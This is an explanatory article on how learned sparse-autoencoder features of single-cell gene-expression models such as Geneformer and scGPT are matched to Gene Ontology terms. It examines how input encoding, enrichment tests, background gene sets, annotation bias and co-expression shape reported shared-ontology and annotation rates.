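# Matching the learned features of gene-expression models to the Gene Ontology, and what shared-ontology fractions show

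## Gene-expression models, their features and the Gene Ontology

A single-cell foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on gene-expression measurements from many individual cells. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use them to very different degrees. Laboratories can estimate how active a gene is in a cell by counting the RNA copies the cell has made of it. Geneformer and scGPT, two well-known single-cell foundation models, learned from such counts for many millions of human cells. Biologists use them for tasks such as sorting cells into types and predicting what happens after a gene is disabled. Neither model was trained on biology texts. To find out what biology the models have learned, researchers split their internal activity into pieces called features and compare each feature with databases in which curators record what genes do. The best known of these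 is the Gene Ontology.

Ihor Kendiukhov's March 2026 preprint, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, made this comparison for pairs of features. Kendiukhov switched off features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. Each pairing of a switched-off feature with one that changed is an edge. Among edges whose two features both had terms from the databases, the features shared at least one term in 52.9% of cases in Geneformer and 53.0% in scGPT. Kendiukhov called this share "biological coherence" and described it as invariant to architecture and cell type. The journal version, published in June 2026, gives slightly different values, 52.4% and 50.9%, and uses the plainer name "shared ontology".

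If two different models both yield a figure near 53%, the agreement may reflect something about cells or only something about the scoring. Which it is depends on the many choices researchers make in getting from the cell to the percentage.

### How a cell becomes model input

The raw data are a large table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count of RNA molecules in each entry. Both models are transformers, the type of network behind language models, which takes in a sequence of items (tokens) and processes each one using information from the others. Unlike the words in a sentence, the genes in a cell have no inherent order, so the developers had to decide how to present them.

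Geneformer represents each cell as a ranked list of genes. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) explains the ranking. The developers divide each gene's expression in the cell by that gene's median non-zero expression across the whole training corpus, then sort the genes from highest to lowest. For example, if gene A has an expression of 100 units in a cell and a median of 200, it scores 0.5. If gene B has an expression of 6 and a median of 2, it scores 3 and ranks above A, although the cell contains far more of A. This scaling lowers the rank of "housekeeping" genes, which almost every cell uses heavily, and raises the rank of genes that distinguish one kind of cell from another. The model receives the ordered gene names, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,271 protein-coding genes, but not the expression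 amounts.

scGPT keeps a version of the amounts. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, divide the non-zero values of each cell into bins that hold equal numbers of genes, and they compute the bin edges afresh for every cell. The top bin therefore always means "among the most active genes here", however deeply a laboratory happened to sequence the sample. The model converts the gene's identity into one vector, its binned value into another and any experimental condition into a third, and adds the three together. Kendiukhov departed from this recipe a little, giving the trained scGPT continuous log-normalised values instead of bins.

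Kendiukhov ran Geneformer with a limit of 2,048 genes per cell and scGPT with a limit of 1,200, so neither model took in a whole cell. In the data used to extract features, the average cell filled 2,028 positions in Geneformer and about 1,187 in scGPT. These averages are so close to the limits that most cells must have had more genes than would fit, and the lowest-ranked ones were left out. Geneformer's input also excludes undetected genes. These omissions affect the labels because a gene that is seldom in the input is unlikely to be among the genes that define a feature.

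### What masked-gene prediction trains

Both models learn by filling gaps. During Geneformer's pretraining, Chen and colleagues hid 15% of the genes in each cell and trained the model to name the missing gene at each hidden position, using the rest of the list. (A table in Kendiukhov's earlier catalogue of features gives Geneformer's objective as next-token prediction, which is a slip.) In scGPT the identity of the hidden gene stays visible and the model has to supply its expression value. With $U$ for the set of hidden genes, $x_j$ for the true value of gene $j$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ for the prediction, training minimises the mean squared error

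$$L = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U} (\tilde{x}_j - x_j)^2 .$$

Cui and colleagues point out that a cell has no "next gene" to predict, so they could not simply copy the way a GPT-style language model is trained. They let the model attend only to the genes with known values and to the gene being predicted. A second round of prediction also uses a summary vector for the whole cell.

A network improves at either task by learning which genes tend to be active together, known as co-expression. If a cell shows several genes that drive cell division, other division genes are more likely to fill the gaps. Neither loss function includes pathway names or information about which gene controls which, so any features that match such categories do so because genes in a category often rise and fall together in the training data.

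Researchers dispute how well the models learn even this much. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested scGPT and an earlier, much smaller Geneformer on the tasks the models were pretrained on. Without its cell summary, scGPT did worse than always predicting the mean, and with the summary it improved only marginally. Geneformer's predicted rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true ones. Chen and colleagues answered part of the criticism with a newer Geneformer. After pretraining on a tenth of the data, it predicted hidden genes significantly better than a baseline that picks the most frequent gene for each rank. That baseline is easy to beat, but the result shows that the model uses the other genes in the cell.

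The cells used for each result also matter. The Geneformer that Kendiukhov studied has 316 million parameters and was trained on about 104 million cells (the 30 million in the same table is for the first version). Its developers left out malignant cells and immortalised cell lines because heavy mutation can change what a gene does. The Geneformer result near 53% comes from K562, a leukaemia cell line and therefore a kind of cell they excluded. The scGPT result comes from Tabula Sapiens, a collection of cells from many human organs that, according to Kedzierska and colleagues, was part of scGPT's pretraining data.

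### From activations to features

Inside a transformer, each gene position has a vector called its activation. The vector starts as the gene's embedding, and each layer adds to it, partly based on the other genes in the cell. Geneformer has 18 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers; scGPT has 12 layers and vectors of 512. Here $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ denotes the activation of one gene, in one cell, at one layer. A gene's $\mathbf{x}$ differs from cell to cell, though perhaps not by much. Chen and colleagues found that Geneformer's vectors for one gene stay close together across cells and well apart from the vectors of other genes, which suggests that a good part of each vector just encodes the gene's identity.

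According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more patterns than it has dimensions by giving each pattern its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the rest, as long as only a few patterns are present at once. Each number in the vector then mixes many patterns, so looking for these directions is more informative than reading the numbers one at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that looks for them. For the catalogue of features that underlies the circuit study, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a separate SAE on each layer of both models. The variety is called TopK, and it works in three steps. It first encodes the activation, after subtracting the training-set mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, into a vector four times as long:

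$$\mathbf{h} = W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \mathbf{h} \in \mathbb{R}^{4d}.$$

It then keeps the $k = 32$ largest entries and sets all the others to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}(\mathbf{h}), \qquad k = 32.$$

Finally it decodes, which means rebuilding the activation from the few entries that remain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

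Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ has length one and gives the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is that feature's activation at this gene in this cell. The columns together form the dictionary, which has 4,608 features per layer for Geneformer and 2,048 for scGPT. Because the SAE can use only 32 features at any one position, it does best with directions that are useful at many positions.

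The SAEs' reconstructions explain an average of 81.7% of the variance in Geneformer's activations across layers and 90.2% in scGPT's, and the features don't capture the rest. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the same feature number in two layers doesn't refer to the same feature.

Feature 3717 in Geneformer's first layer is a typical successful match. The genes that activate it most strongly include CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, and Kendiukhov labels it a cell-cycle feature. The label comes from comparing the feature with the databases after training. The SAE's loss function rewards accurate reconstruction, regardless of whether a direction tracks a biological process, the identity of a few genes or a quirk of the measurement. A separate study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), trained SAEs on Geneformer, scGPT and a third model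 and found both biological and technical signals among the features.

The number of features also calls for caution, because the researcher sets the size of the dictionary. Kendiukhov counts 82,525 active features in Geneformer and concludes that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. That count is the total across 18 separate dictionaries, each four times as wide as the model. Dictionaries eight times as wide might well have produced a larger count from the same model.

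### The Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology consists of a vocabulary of terms for what genes do and a set of annotations, each linking one gene's product (usually a protein) to one term. The vocabulary has three branches. *Molecular function* covers what a single protein or complex does, *cellular component* covers where it does it, and *biological process* covers the larger job it contributes to. The Gene Ontology website gives the example of the human protein cytochrome c, which has oxidoreductase activity, is located in the mitochondrial intermembrane space and takes part in oxidative phosphorylation.

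The July 2025 release of the Gene Ontology has 39,906 terms, of which 25,699 are biological processes (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). Kendiukhov uses only the biological-process branch. A biological process in the ontology is broader than a pathway, and the annotations do not record which step depends on which. If two features share the term "DNA repair", the term therefore does not indicate which of them should influence the other.

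The terms form a graph that runs from broad to narrow, and a term can have more than one parent. For example, "hexose biosynthetic process" (making six-carbon sugars) falls under both "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process". A gene product annotated to a term is also implicitly annotated to all the broader terms above it. *Transitivity in GO*, from the Alliance of Genome Resources, gives the example of a gene product with protein kinase activity, which also has kinase activity and every broader activity. The reverse does not hold, because a kinase need not be a protein kinase. Negative annotations instead apply to narrower terms, so a gene product that does *not* have kinase activity does not have any of the narrower kinds either.

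This rule has large effects on counts of shared terms. Because a curator's annotations also apply to the broader terms above, a broad term's gene list includes the genes of all the narrower terms beneath it. A gene for making hexoses and a gene for breaking them down may share no narrow term, yet both belong to "hexose metabolic process" and, above that, "metabolic process". Two features can likewise share a term so broad that the match means little. A single real similarity can also produce a chain of shared terms, one for each level of the graph.

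The annotations also vary in quality, and each has an evidence code that identifies the type of support behind it. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups: experimental, phylogenetic, computational, author statements, curator statements and automatic. IDA marks a direct laboratory assay. IBA marks a function that a reviewer has inferred from related genes through a common ancestor. IEA marks an automatic annotation that nobody has reviewed individually. IEP, one of the experimental codes, stands for "inferred from expression pattern". IEP annotations rest on the same type of data as the models do, so a feature's match to them is less independent than it looks.

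Aleksander and colleagues count 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support across all species. In humans, experimental annotations cover 68% of protein-coding genes, and a reviewed set that adds evolutionary inference now covers 84%. They also report that researchers who test gene lists against only the reviewed set get far fewer matching terms than with all human annotations, but still find the relevant ones. The number of terms a feature matches therefore depends partly on which annotations a researcher uses and when they were released. In under three years the consortium added 768 terms and retired 4,173, and it asks users to state which release they used because the results of such tests can change.

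### The four other databases

Kendiukhov combines the Gene Ontology with four other sources and treats an entry in any of them as an ontology term, which is imprecise but convenient.

- KEGG records pathways, each with the genes that take part in it.
- Reactome also records pathways, which it breaks down into sequences of binding and catalysis events.
- STRING records pairs of proteins that interact, with a confidence score; the published circuit study accepts pairs from 0.7 upward.
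- TRRUST records which transcription factors (proteins that turn genes up or down) regulate which target genes.

Kendiukhov found about 340,000 statistically significant matches between features and database entries across Geneformer's 18 layers, but the databases contributed very unequally. Reactome supplied 154,253 matches, the Gene Ontology 145,106 and KEGG 34,486. STRING and TRRUST together supplied 6,708, or about 2%. A term shared by two Geneformer features is therefore most likely a process or a pathway, and only rarely a record of one gene regulating another.

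## From a feature to a list of ontology terms

The five databases are collections of gene lists, so a feature has to become a gene list too before anyone can compare it with them. For the catalogue of Geneformer and scGPT features, which Kendiukhov calls an atlas, the conversion took four steps:

1. Average the feature's activation for each gene, and keep the 20 genes with the highest averages.
2. For each ontology term, count how many of the 20 genes belong to it.
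3. Calculate how often a random list of 20 genes would do at least as well.
4. Correct for the large number of terms, and keep those that still pass.

The terms that remain are the feature's term set. Kendiukhov applied this procedure to every feature that fired at least once in 100,000 gene positions held back from training.

The first step discards a lot of information. All 20 genes on a feature's list count equally, whatever their rank. The list has 20 genes whether the feature fires on five or 500, so if it fires on only five, most of the list consists of genes that barely activate it. Rare genes can also rank too high. A gene that appears in only three cells, and happens to activate the feature strongly in all three, may outrank one with a solid activation in every cell.

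### The enrichment test

The third step is an enrichment test, here a one-sided Fisher's exact test. Let $N$ be the number of genes in the background set (the genes from which the list could have come), $K$ the number of those that belong to the term, $n$ the length of the list and $k$ the number of hits, meaning genes on the list that belong to the term. If the list were a random draw, the probability of $k$ or more hits would be

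$$p = P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

The denominator counts every possible list of $n$ genes, and each numerator counts the lists with exactly $i$ genes from the term. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the probability of drawing three aces from a deck. "One-sided" means that the test checks only for more hits than expected by chance.

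If the background has 20,000 genes and a term has 200, a random list of 20 genes would have 0.2 hits on average. A feature with 3 hits in its list of 20 has 15 times the expected number, and the formula gives $p \approx 0.001$. That looks like strong evidence, although the other 17 genes are not in the term. Small terms need even fewer hits. For a term with ten genes, two hits give $p \approx 0.00004$, so a feature can be labeled based on only a tenth of its list.

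A p-value of 0.001 means little when a researcher tests thousands of terms, because a few will reach it by luck. Kendiukhov therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With $m$ terms, one sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05 .$$

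Every term up to that position counts as significant. If $m$ is 1,000, a term that is the only one to pass needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, and the three hits above fall short. But if 20 terms have p-values of 0.001 or less, all 20 pass, since $20/1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 0.001$. In the Gene Ontology, a list with a surplus of genes from a narrow term often also has a surplus from the broader terms above it, and having several low p-values together makes each of these terms more likely to pass.

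Kendiukhov does not specify whether the correction is applied to each feature separately or to all features together. If it is applied separately, a feature with a random list has at most about a 5% chance of getting any term. In the atlas, 52.4% of Geneformer's features got terms, so chance matches from running many tests can't explain most of them. Any serious problem must lie in what the formula treats as a random list.

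### Which genes the list could have come from

The p-value depends heavily on $N$. Suppose the cells in the experiment express only 5,000 genes, and 150 of the term's 200 genes are among them. A random list now has 0.6 hits on average instead of 0.2, and the same three hits give $p \approx 0.02$, twenty times the earlier value. The other 15,000 genes could never have been on the list, so including them in $N$ makes any list of expressed genes look special. In the example with 1,000 terms, a lone term would need four hits to pass against the background of 20,000 and six against the background of 5,000.

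Kendiukhov names the test, the correction and the cut-off used for the atlas, but not the background set. The supplementary tables of enrichment counts don't give it either, and the published circuit study cites only what Kendiukhov calls "standard hypergeometric-with-multiple-testing protocols".

The candidate backgrounds differ widely in size. Geneformer's vocabulary has 20,271 genes. scGPT's has about 60,700 entries, and with a background that large, the three hits from the example would give $p \approx 0.00004$, low enough for a lone term to pass. The defensible choice is the set of genes that appeared in at least one input cell, because only those genes could have had an average activation. Geneformer's input was 2,000 K562 cells, in which genes specific to other tissues are mostly silent. A background of all human genes would therefore bias the test for every K562 feature toward finding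 enrichment in processes that K562 cells run, such as cell division. The atlas's annotation rates may be too high as a result, but measuring the excess would require repeating the tests against a stated background.

### One feature, many terms

Geneformer's roughly 340,000 significant matches are spread very unevenly over 43,241 features, with an average of about eight terms per feature. According to Kendiukhov's circuit preprint, feature 3717, the cell-cycle feature in the first layer, shares 113 terms with a single feature in the next layer, so it must match at least 113 terms itself.

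A feature can match many terms, so its short label depends on which one is chosen. Feature 3717 is labeled "Cell cycle (G2/M)", the stage just before a cell divides, in the atlas and "DNA Repair" in the preprint, where Kendiukhov uses its link to the next layer as an example of how repair depends on detecting damage. Both labels are reasonable, since cells check their DNA before dividing and the two processes share many genes. But they suggest different interpretations of what the model is doing, and the enrichment test gives no grounds for preferring one. The shared-ontology fraction avoids this problem because Kendiukhov calculates it from whole term sets, not from the labels.

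### Other ways to get the gene list

Ranking genes by activation works only if the SAE takes one vector per gene as input. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) trains SAEs on vectors that each summarise a whole cell, so a feature has one activation per cell and none per gene. Its pipeline, scFeatureLens, therefore links a feature to genes by comparing the cells in the top 1% of the feature's activation with up to 1,000 cells in which the feature is zero. It runs a t-test on each gene and keeps the genes with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 and at least a twofold difference in expression between the two groups. If no gene qualifies, the pipeline raises the p-value threshold to 0.05 and drops the twofold requirement.

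Schuster then tests the list against every Gene Ontology term that has between 20 and 500 genes in the data, using a binomial test (a close relative of Fisher's test) and a second test on the ranked size of the changes. The background set is the 13,431 genes measured in the data. The cut-off is looser than the atlas's, because Schuster recorded terms with p-values below 0.01 and calculated the false discovery rate separately. At least 2,596 terms were tested, since that many matched at least one feature, and an uncorrected cut-off of 0.01 would let through about 26 of them per feature by chance. The real number of chance matches is probably lower, because many features have no terms at all. Even so, Schuster's averages of 95.5 terms per active feature for one model and 48.7 for another may include chance matches.

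Comparing cells has another weakness. If a feature fires only in B cells, every gene that sets B cells apart lands on the list, whether or not it has any influence on the feature. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, tackle this by intervening on the input, a method they call counterfactual attribution. They take a cell $x$ in which the feature is strong and find the most similar cell in which it is zero. Then they copy the expression of one gene $g$ from the second cell into the first and measure how far the feature's activation $z$ drops:

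$$a_g = z(x) - z(x_{g}),$$

where $x_g$ is the cell with that one gene replaced. They repeat this for every gene, average over ten strongly activating cells with three counterparts each, and rank the genes by their scores. The counterpart will often be a cell of the same type, so genes that merely mark the type tend to have similar values in both cells and score low.

Claye and colleagues use gene set enrichment analysis, which detects terms whose genes gather near the top of the ranked list and uses the whole list instead of cutting it at a fixed length. They also checked their rankings by deleting genes, and found that attribution identifies the genes that drive a feature more precisely than differences in expression do. Attribution can still miss genes that substitute for one another, because replacing either one alone may change the feature very little.

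Their work on scGPT also shows how few genes an enrichment test may have to work with. A biological process in the Gene Ontology has an average of 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT takes in, compared with 9.1 among the 8,000 genes of scVI, the other model they studied. For many terms, the result therefore depends on one or two genes.

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, an April 2026 write-up of experiments on another single-cell foundation model, keeps the ranking by activation but lets the list length follow the feature. With $F_{ij}$ for the average activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$, the length is the participation ratio

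$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}.$$

A feature that fires equally on 50 genes has a ratio of 50. A feature with an activation of 3 on one gene and 1 on each of nine others has a ratio of $18^2/90 = 3.6$, because the one strong gene dominates. The median in *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) is about 25 genes, close to the atlas's 20, but some features have a single gene and others have thousands.

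This suits the features better than a fixed length, but it changes what the test can detect. Three hits in a list of 20 gave $p \approx 0.001$ in the first example, while 15 hits in a list of 100, the same proportion, give $p < 10^{-12}$. So a feature with many genes can pass with only a slight surplus of genes from a term, while a feature with one gene can hardly pass at all.

### Annotation rates and their designs

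The annotation rate is the share of features with at least one significant term. The table lists the published rates and the choices behind them.

| Study and model | One activation per | Gene list | Terms and cut-off | Annotation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | gene in a cell | top 20 genes | five databases, corrected, 5% | 52.4% of 82,525 |
| Kendiukhov, scGPT | gene in a cell | top 20 genes | five databases, corrected, 5% | 31.0% of 24,527 |
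| Schuster, multiDGD | cell | genes that differ between high- and zero-activation cells | Gene Ontology, p < 0.01 | 82% of 5,318 |
| Schuster, Geneformer | cell | genes that differ between high- and zero-activation cells | Gene Ontology, p < 0.01 | 75% of 7,073 |
| *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, SAE features | gene in a cell | length follows the feature's spread | Gene Ontology, corrected, 5% | 64% of 5,120 |
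| *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, raw neurons | gene in a cell | length follows the neuron's spread | Gene Ontology, corrected, 5% | about 34% |

The last column does not rank the models by how much biology they have learned, even though multiDGD, a small generative model of single-cell data, has the highest rate. Geneformer appears twice, at 52.4% and 75%. Schuster used a different version of the model, with 20 layers instead of 18, and bone marrow cells of several sharply different types instead of K562 cells. The gene lists, databases and cut-offs also differ. Any of these differences could change the rate by a large amount, and no study has varied them one at a time.

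The rate also depends on the layer. In the atlas, Geneformer's rate falls from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in layer 8, recovers to 56.2% in layer 11 and ends at 47.0%. Kendiukhov interprets this as a progression from molecular machinery through abstract computation to prediction. That may be right, but the rates only show that lists from some layers match the databases more often. A study of a single layer, like the one on AIDO.Cell, could get a rate anywhere in such a range.

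Comparisons within a study are safer but still need care. Kendiukhov used the same procedure for both models and suggests that scGPT's lower rate may come from its continuous input values, which could spread information more evenly over the features. However, the models received different cells and had dictionaries of different sizes. scGPT's vocabulary also includes many entries that aren't protein-coding genes, and the databases have fewer annotations for these. This evidence isn't enough to attribute the 21-point gap to the models' design.

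The best-controlled comparison is between SAE features and raw neurons in AIDO.Cell, since both come from the same layer and the same blood cells. The conference abstract, *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, also gives the figures of 64% and 34%. Claye and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in scGPT and scVI, both with enrichment analysis and with an immunologist who judged features and neurons without knowing which were which. These results give decent support to the claim that SAE features match known biology more often than single neurons do. They give weaker support for SAEs in particular, because in AIDO.Cell the components from independent component analysis, a much older way of splitting up a signal, matched terms about as specific as those of the SAE features.

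### Features that follow the spelling of gene names

Cell2Sentence is a good case for examining how badly a correct enrichment test can mislead. It is a language model that receives a cell as text listing the names of its genes from most to least active. Like other language models, it splits long words into fragments, so one gene name can occupy several positions.

In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on this model. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reproduces the output of one processing step inside the network instead of rebuilding its own input. The researchers drew 20 features at random from layer 12 and looked at the fragments that activated them. They judged seven interpretable at the gene level, meaning that each fired consistently on a specific gene or gene family. With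 a sample of 20, the true share of interpretable features could plausibly be between about 15% and 60%. Interpretable features were also hard to separate from the rest, since the researchers accepted one that fires on the "X" in YBX1 and YBX3 but rejected one that fires on the "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2.

Several of the rejected features respond only to characters in gene names. One fires on a "2" at the end of gene names. Another fires on the "3" in RPS3 and RPS3A, which both encode proteins of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. A third fires on the "OL" in GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3. These names begin with "GOL" because all three genes encode proteins of the Golgi apparatus, which sorts proteins in the cell. Hosokawa and colleagues read the fragments by eye and ran no enrichment test. If they had run one, the "OL" feature might well have come out as a Golgi feature.

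Ribosomal genes are a more extreme example. Most genes for ribosomal proteins have names that start with RPL or RPS. If a feature fired only on the fragment "RPL", its 20 top genes would all be ribosomal, and for a translation term with 200 genes in a background of 20,000 the p-value would be below $10^{-40}$. The result would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, and it should, because the genes do take part in translation. But it would be wrong to conclude that the feature responds to translation.

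Checking other genes could expose the error. FAU and RACK1 encode parts of the ribosome but lack the prefix, while RPS6KA1 has the prefix but encodes a signalling enzyme. A feature for translation should fire on FAU and RACK1, and a feature for spelling should fire on names like RPS6KA1. An enrichment test doesn't include this comparison because it uses only the top 20 genes, regardless of why they rank there.

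This particular mistake can't occur in Geneformer or scGPT, because neither model receives the letters of a gene's name. A similar mistake is still possible, because ribosomal genes share more than their function and their names. For instance, they are among the most active genes in most cells, so an scGPT feature that only tracked high expression values could also end up with a list full of ribosomal genes and a translation label.

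### What follows from a significant term

A significant term supports only the claim that, among the 20 genes that activate the feature most, more belong to the term than one would expect in a random list of 20 from the background set. It doesn't show that most of the 20 belong (only three did in the earlier example), that the feature responds to the term's other genes (197 in that example), or that the feature's activation rises when the process speeds up in a cell.

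Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the feature for anything related to the term. Kendiukhov tried one on 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer's layer 11. Switching off a feature changed the model's predictions more at the positions of the term's genes than at other positions, by a median factor of 2.36. The factor exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features. The largest was 114.5, for a feature labelled as negative regulation of cell differentiation, but its exact size means little because the change at the other positions was only 0.002.

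This is better evidence than the enrichment test alone, though some of the effect follows from how the feature was labeled. The term's genes include those from the top-20 list that gave the feature its label. The feature is most active at those genes' positions, so removing it alters the model's activations most there. A fairer check would leave out the genes on the list and measure the effect on the rest of the term. In scGPT the same experiment found no such effect, with a median factor of 0.98 and no feature reaching 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the input, in which every gene had the value 1 because the original expression values were no longer available. This is plausible, but scGPT's labels still lack support from this kind of test.

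The absence of a term is just as easy to overinterpret. Nearly half of Geneformer's features have none. Some of these may be noise, while others may reflect biology that no curator has recorded, or a real process with too few genes on the list to pass the test. Kendiukhov grouped the unannotated features by their top genes and found that 2–3% form clusters of their own, including clusters for ribosomal proteins and mitochondrial assembly. The databases cover both subjects well, which suggests that the procedure misses some matches a biologist would recognize immediately. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unannotated features also tend to activate together with annotated ones, but Kendiukhov notes that this is almost unavoidable when 6 to 12 groups per layer contain nearly every feature.

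## Why a gene list can match the ontology without the model's help

A feature's top genes can match a term because the model learned something about that process, but they can also match for reasons unrelated to the model. Curators know far more about some genes than others, genes already vary together in the raw data, terms overlap, and some annotations come from expression measurements. All of these could produce significant terms for gene lists that didn't come from a model.

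### Well-studied genes match more terms

Genes differ widely in how many Gene Ontology terms they belong to. According to *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* (2025), TGFB1, the gene for a much-studied signalling protein, has more than 1,000 terms, C6orf62 has two, and 611 protein-coding genes have none. A list that contains TGFB1 already overlaps with more than 1,000 terms. If one of those terms is very small, one more gene from it may be enough to give the feature a label.

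Feature 2829 in Geneformer's first layer has TGFB1 among its strongest genes, and Kendiukhov found matches for the feature in all five databases. Its label, MAPK/TGFβ signalling, may well be right, but a feature with C6orf62 in place of TGFB1 would have had far fewer chances to match anything.

This imbalance has grown. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all genes have equally many annotations and approaches 1 if one gene has them all. For human genes in the Gene Ontology, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the average number of annotations per gene rose from about 3 to about 11. Two randomly chosen genes therefore differed by fewer than two annotations on average in 2001 and by about ten in 2017. Reactome, the largest source of matches in the atlas, had a coefficient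 of 0.33. The paper attributes the growth to a cycle in which researchers run an experiment, look up the enriched terms, and then study the genes that already have those terms, which adds annotations to those genes and leaves the rest unstudied.

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, worked out how much this matters for predicting what genes do. They gave each gene $g$ a multifunctionality score,

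$$M(g) = \sum_{t \,\ni\, g} \frac{1}{K_t\,(N-K_t)},$$

where the sum runs over the terms that include the gene, $K_t$ is the number of genes in term $t$ and $N-K_t$ the number outside it. The score behaves much like a count of the gene's terms, except that small terms weigh more. Gillis and Pavlidis then used a single ranking of genes by this score to "predict" the members of 10,127 different terms. Given one gene from a term and one from outside it, the ranking put the member higher 90% of the time on average.

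That result is circular, as they point out, because the terms determine the score. But real data partly reproduce the ranking. When they ordered genes by number of co-expression partners, the figure was still 58%, and when they used the number of protein interactions, it was 63%. A prediction program that used the full interaction network reached 70%. Since chance is 50%, about two-thirds of the program's improvement over chance could have come from the interaction counts alone.

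Their yeast test is closer to the shared-ontology fraction because they compared the ontology terms of linked genes. In artificial networks that they built using only each gene's number of connections, the terms of linked genes were about three-quarters as similar as in the real networks.

Kendiukhov does not report checking whether SAE features favour well-studied genes, but there are reasons to expect that they do. Pritykin, Ghersi and Singh (2015), in *Genome-Wide Detection and Analysis of Multifunctional Genes*, found that genes with several functions are active in more tissues than other annotated genes. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (2026) reports that understudied genes tend to have lower and more tissue-specific expression. Since Geneformer receives only detected genes, its input from K562 cells probably leans toward well-studied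 genes. Limiting the background set to expressed genes would correct for only part of this, because those genes also differ widely in how many ontology terms they have.

Feature 1116, from the same layer as the TGFB1 feature, has the label "B cell activation", although K562 cells are not B cells. Its strongest genes include JAK1 and SQSTM1, which many cell types use for many purposes. The label may simply reflect how many ontology terms such genes have. It could also reflect co-expression that Geneformer learned from B cells during training. The enrichment test can't distinguish between these explanations.

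Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis (2016), in *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful*, found that heavily annotated genes produce unspecific terms whose significance is fragile. One of their remedies, as described in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (2022), is to repeat the test without the most multifunctional genes and see which terms remain significant. This could help check robustness, but it doesn't justify removing those genes permanently. The documentation of ErmineJ, enrichment software from Pavlidis's laboratory, advises against filtering them out beforehand because they are important. It also warns that even a weak bias toward them can strongly affect the results, and that the problem occurs in KEGG as well as in the Gene Ontology.

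### Genes that come in groups

Even if every gene had the same number of terms, the p-values would still be too small. The enrichment test compares a feature's list with genes drawn independently, but co-expressed genes tend to enter a list together.

As an extreme example, suppose that 20,000 genes form 2,000 blocks of ten, and that the genes in a block always rise and fall together. A method that groups genes by their pattern of activity will select whole blocks, so a list of 20 genes consists of two blocks. Suppose these are chosen at random. If a term has 200 genes, including all ten from a particular block, the list has a probability of 2/2,000, or 0.001, of containing that block. Fisher's test treats the ten genes as separate draws and gives $p \approx 10^{-15}$. If the ten genes also share 30 other terms of similar size, selecting that one block gives the feature 31 significant terms.

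The same effect can raise the annotation rate. If half the blocks have a term of this kind, a list of two random blocks has a $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ chance of at least one significant term. Only 31% of the blocks would need such a term to reach Geneformer's 52.4%. Real co-expression is much looser, so we can't use this example to estimate the size of the effect in Geneformer, but it shows that the annotation rate can exceed one half even when the blocks are chosen at random.

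Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, measured the problem with less extreme correlations. They simulated 5,000 data sets, each with 10,000 genes in 20 people, and divided the genes into 100 sets of 100, with correlations only between genes in the same set. They split the people into two groups, listed the genes that appeared to differ between the groups, and tested each set for enrichment. No gene truly differed between the groups, so every significant set was a false positive.

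| Correlation within a set | Sets with p below 0.001 | Sets with p below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 9.7% | 5.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the test produced p-values below 0.001 about 49 times as often as it should, and the excess was far larger for very small p-values. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction can't fix this because it assumes the p-values are valid, so the smallest ones still pass.

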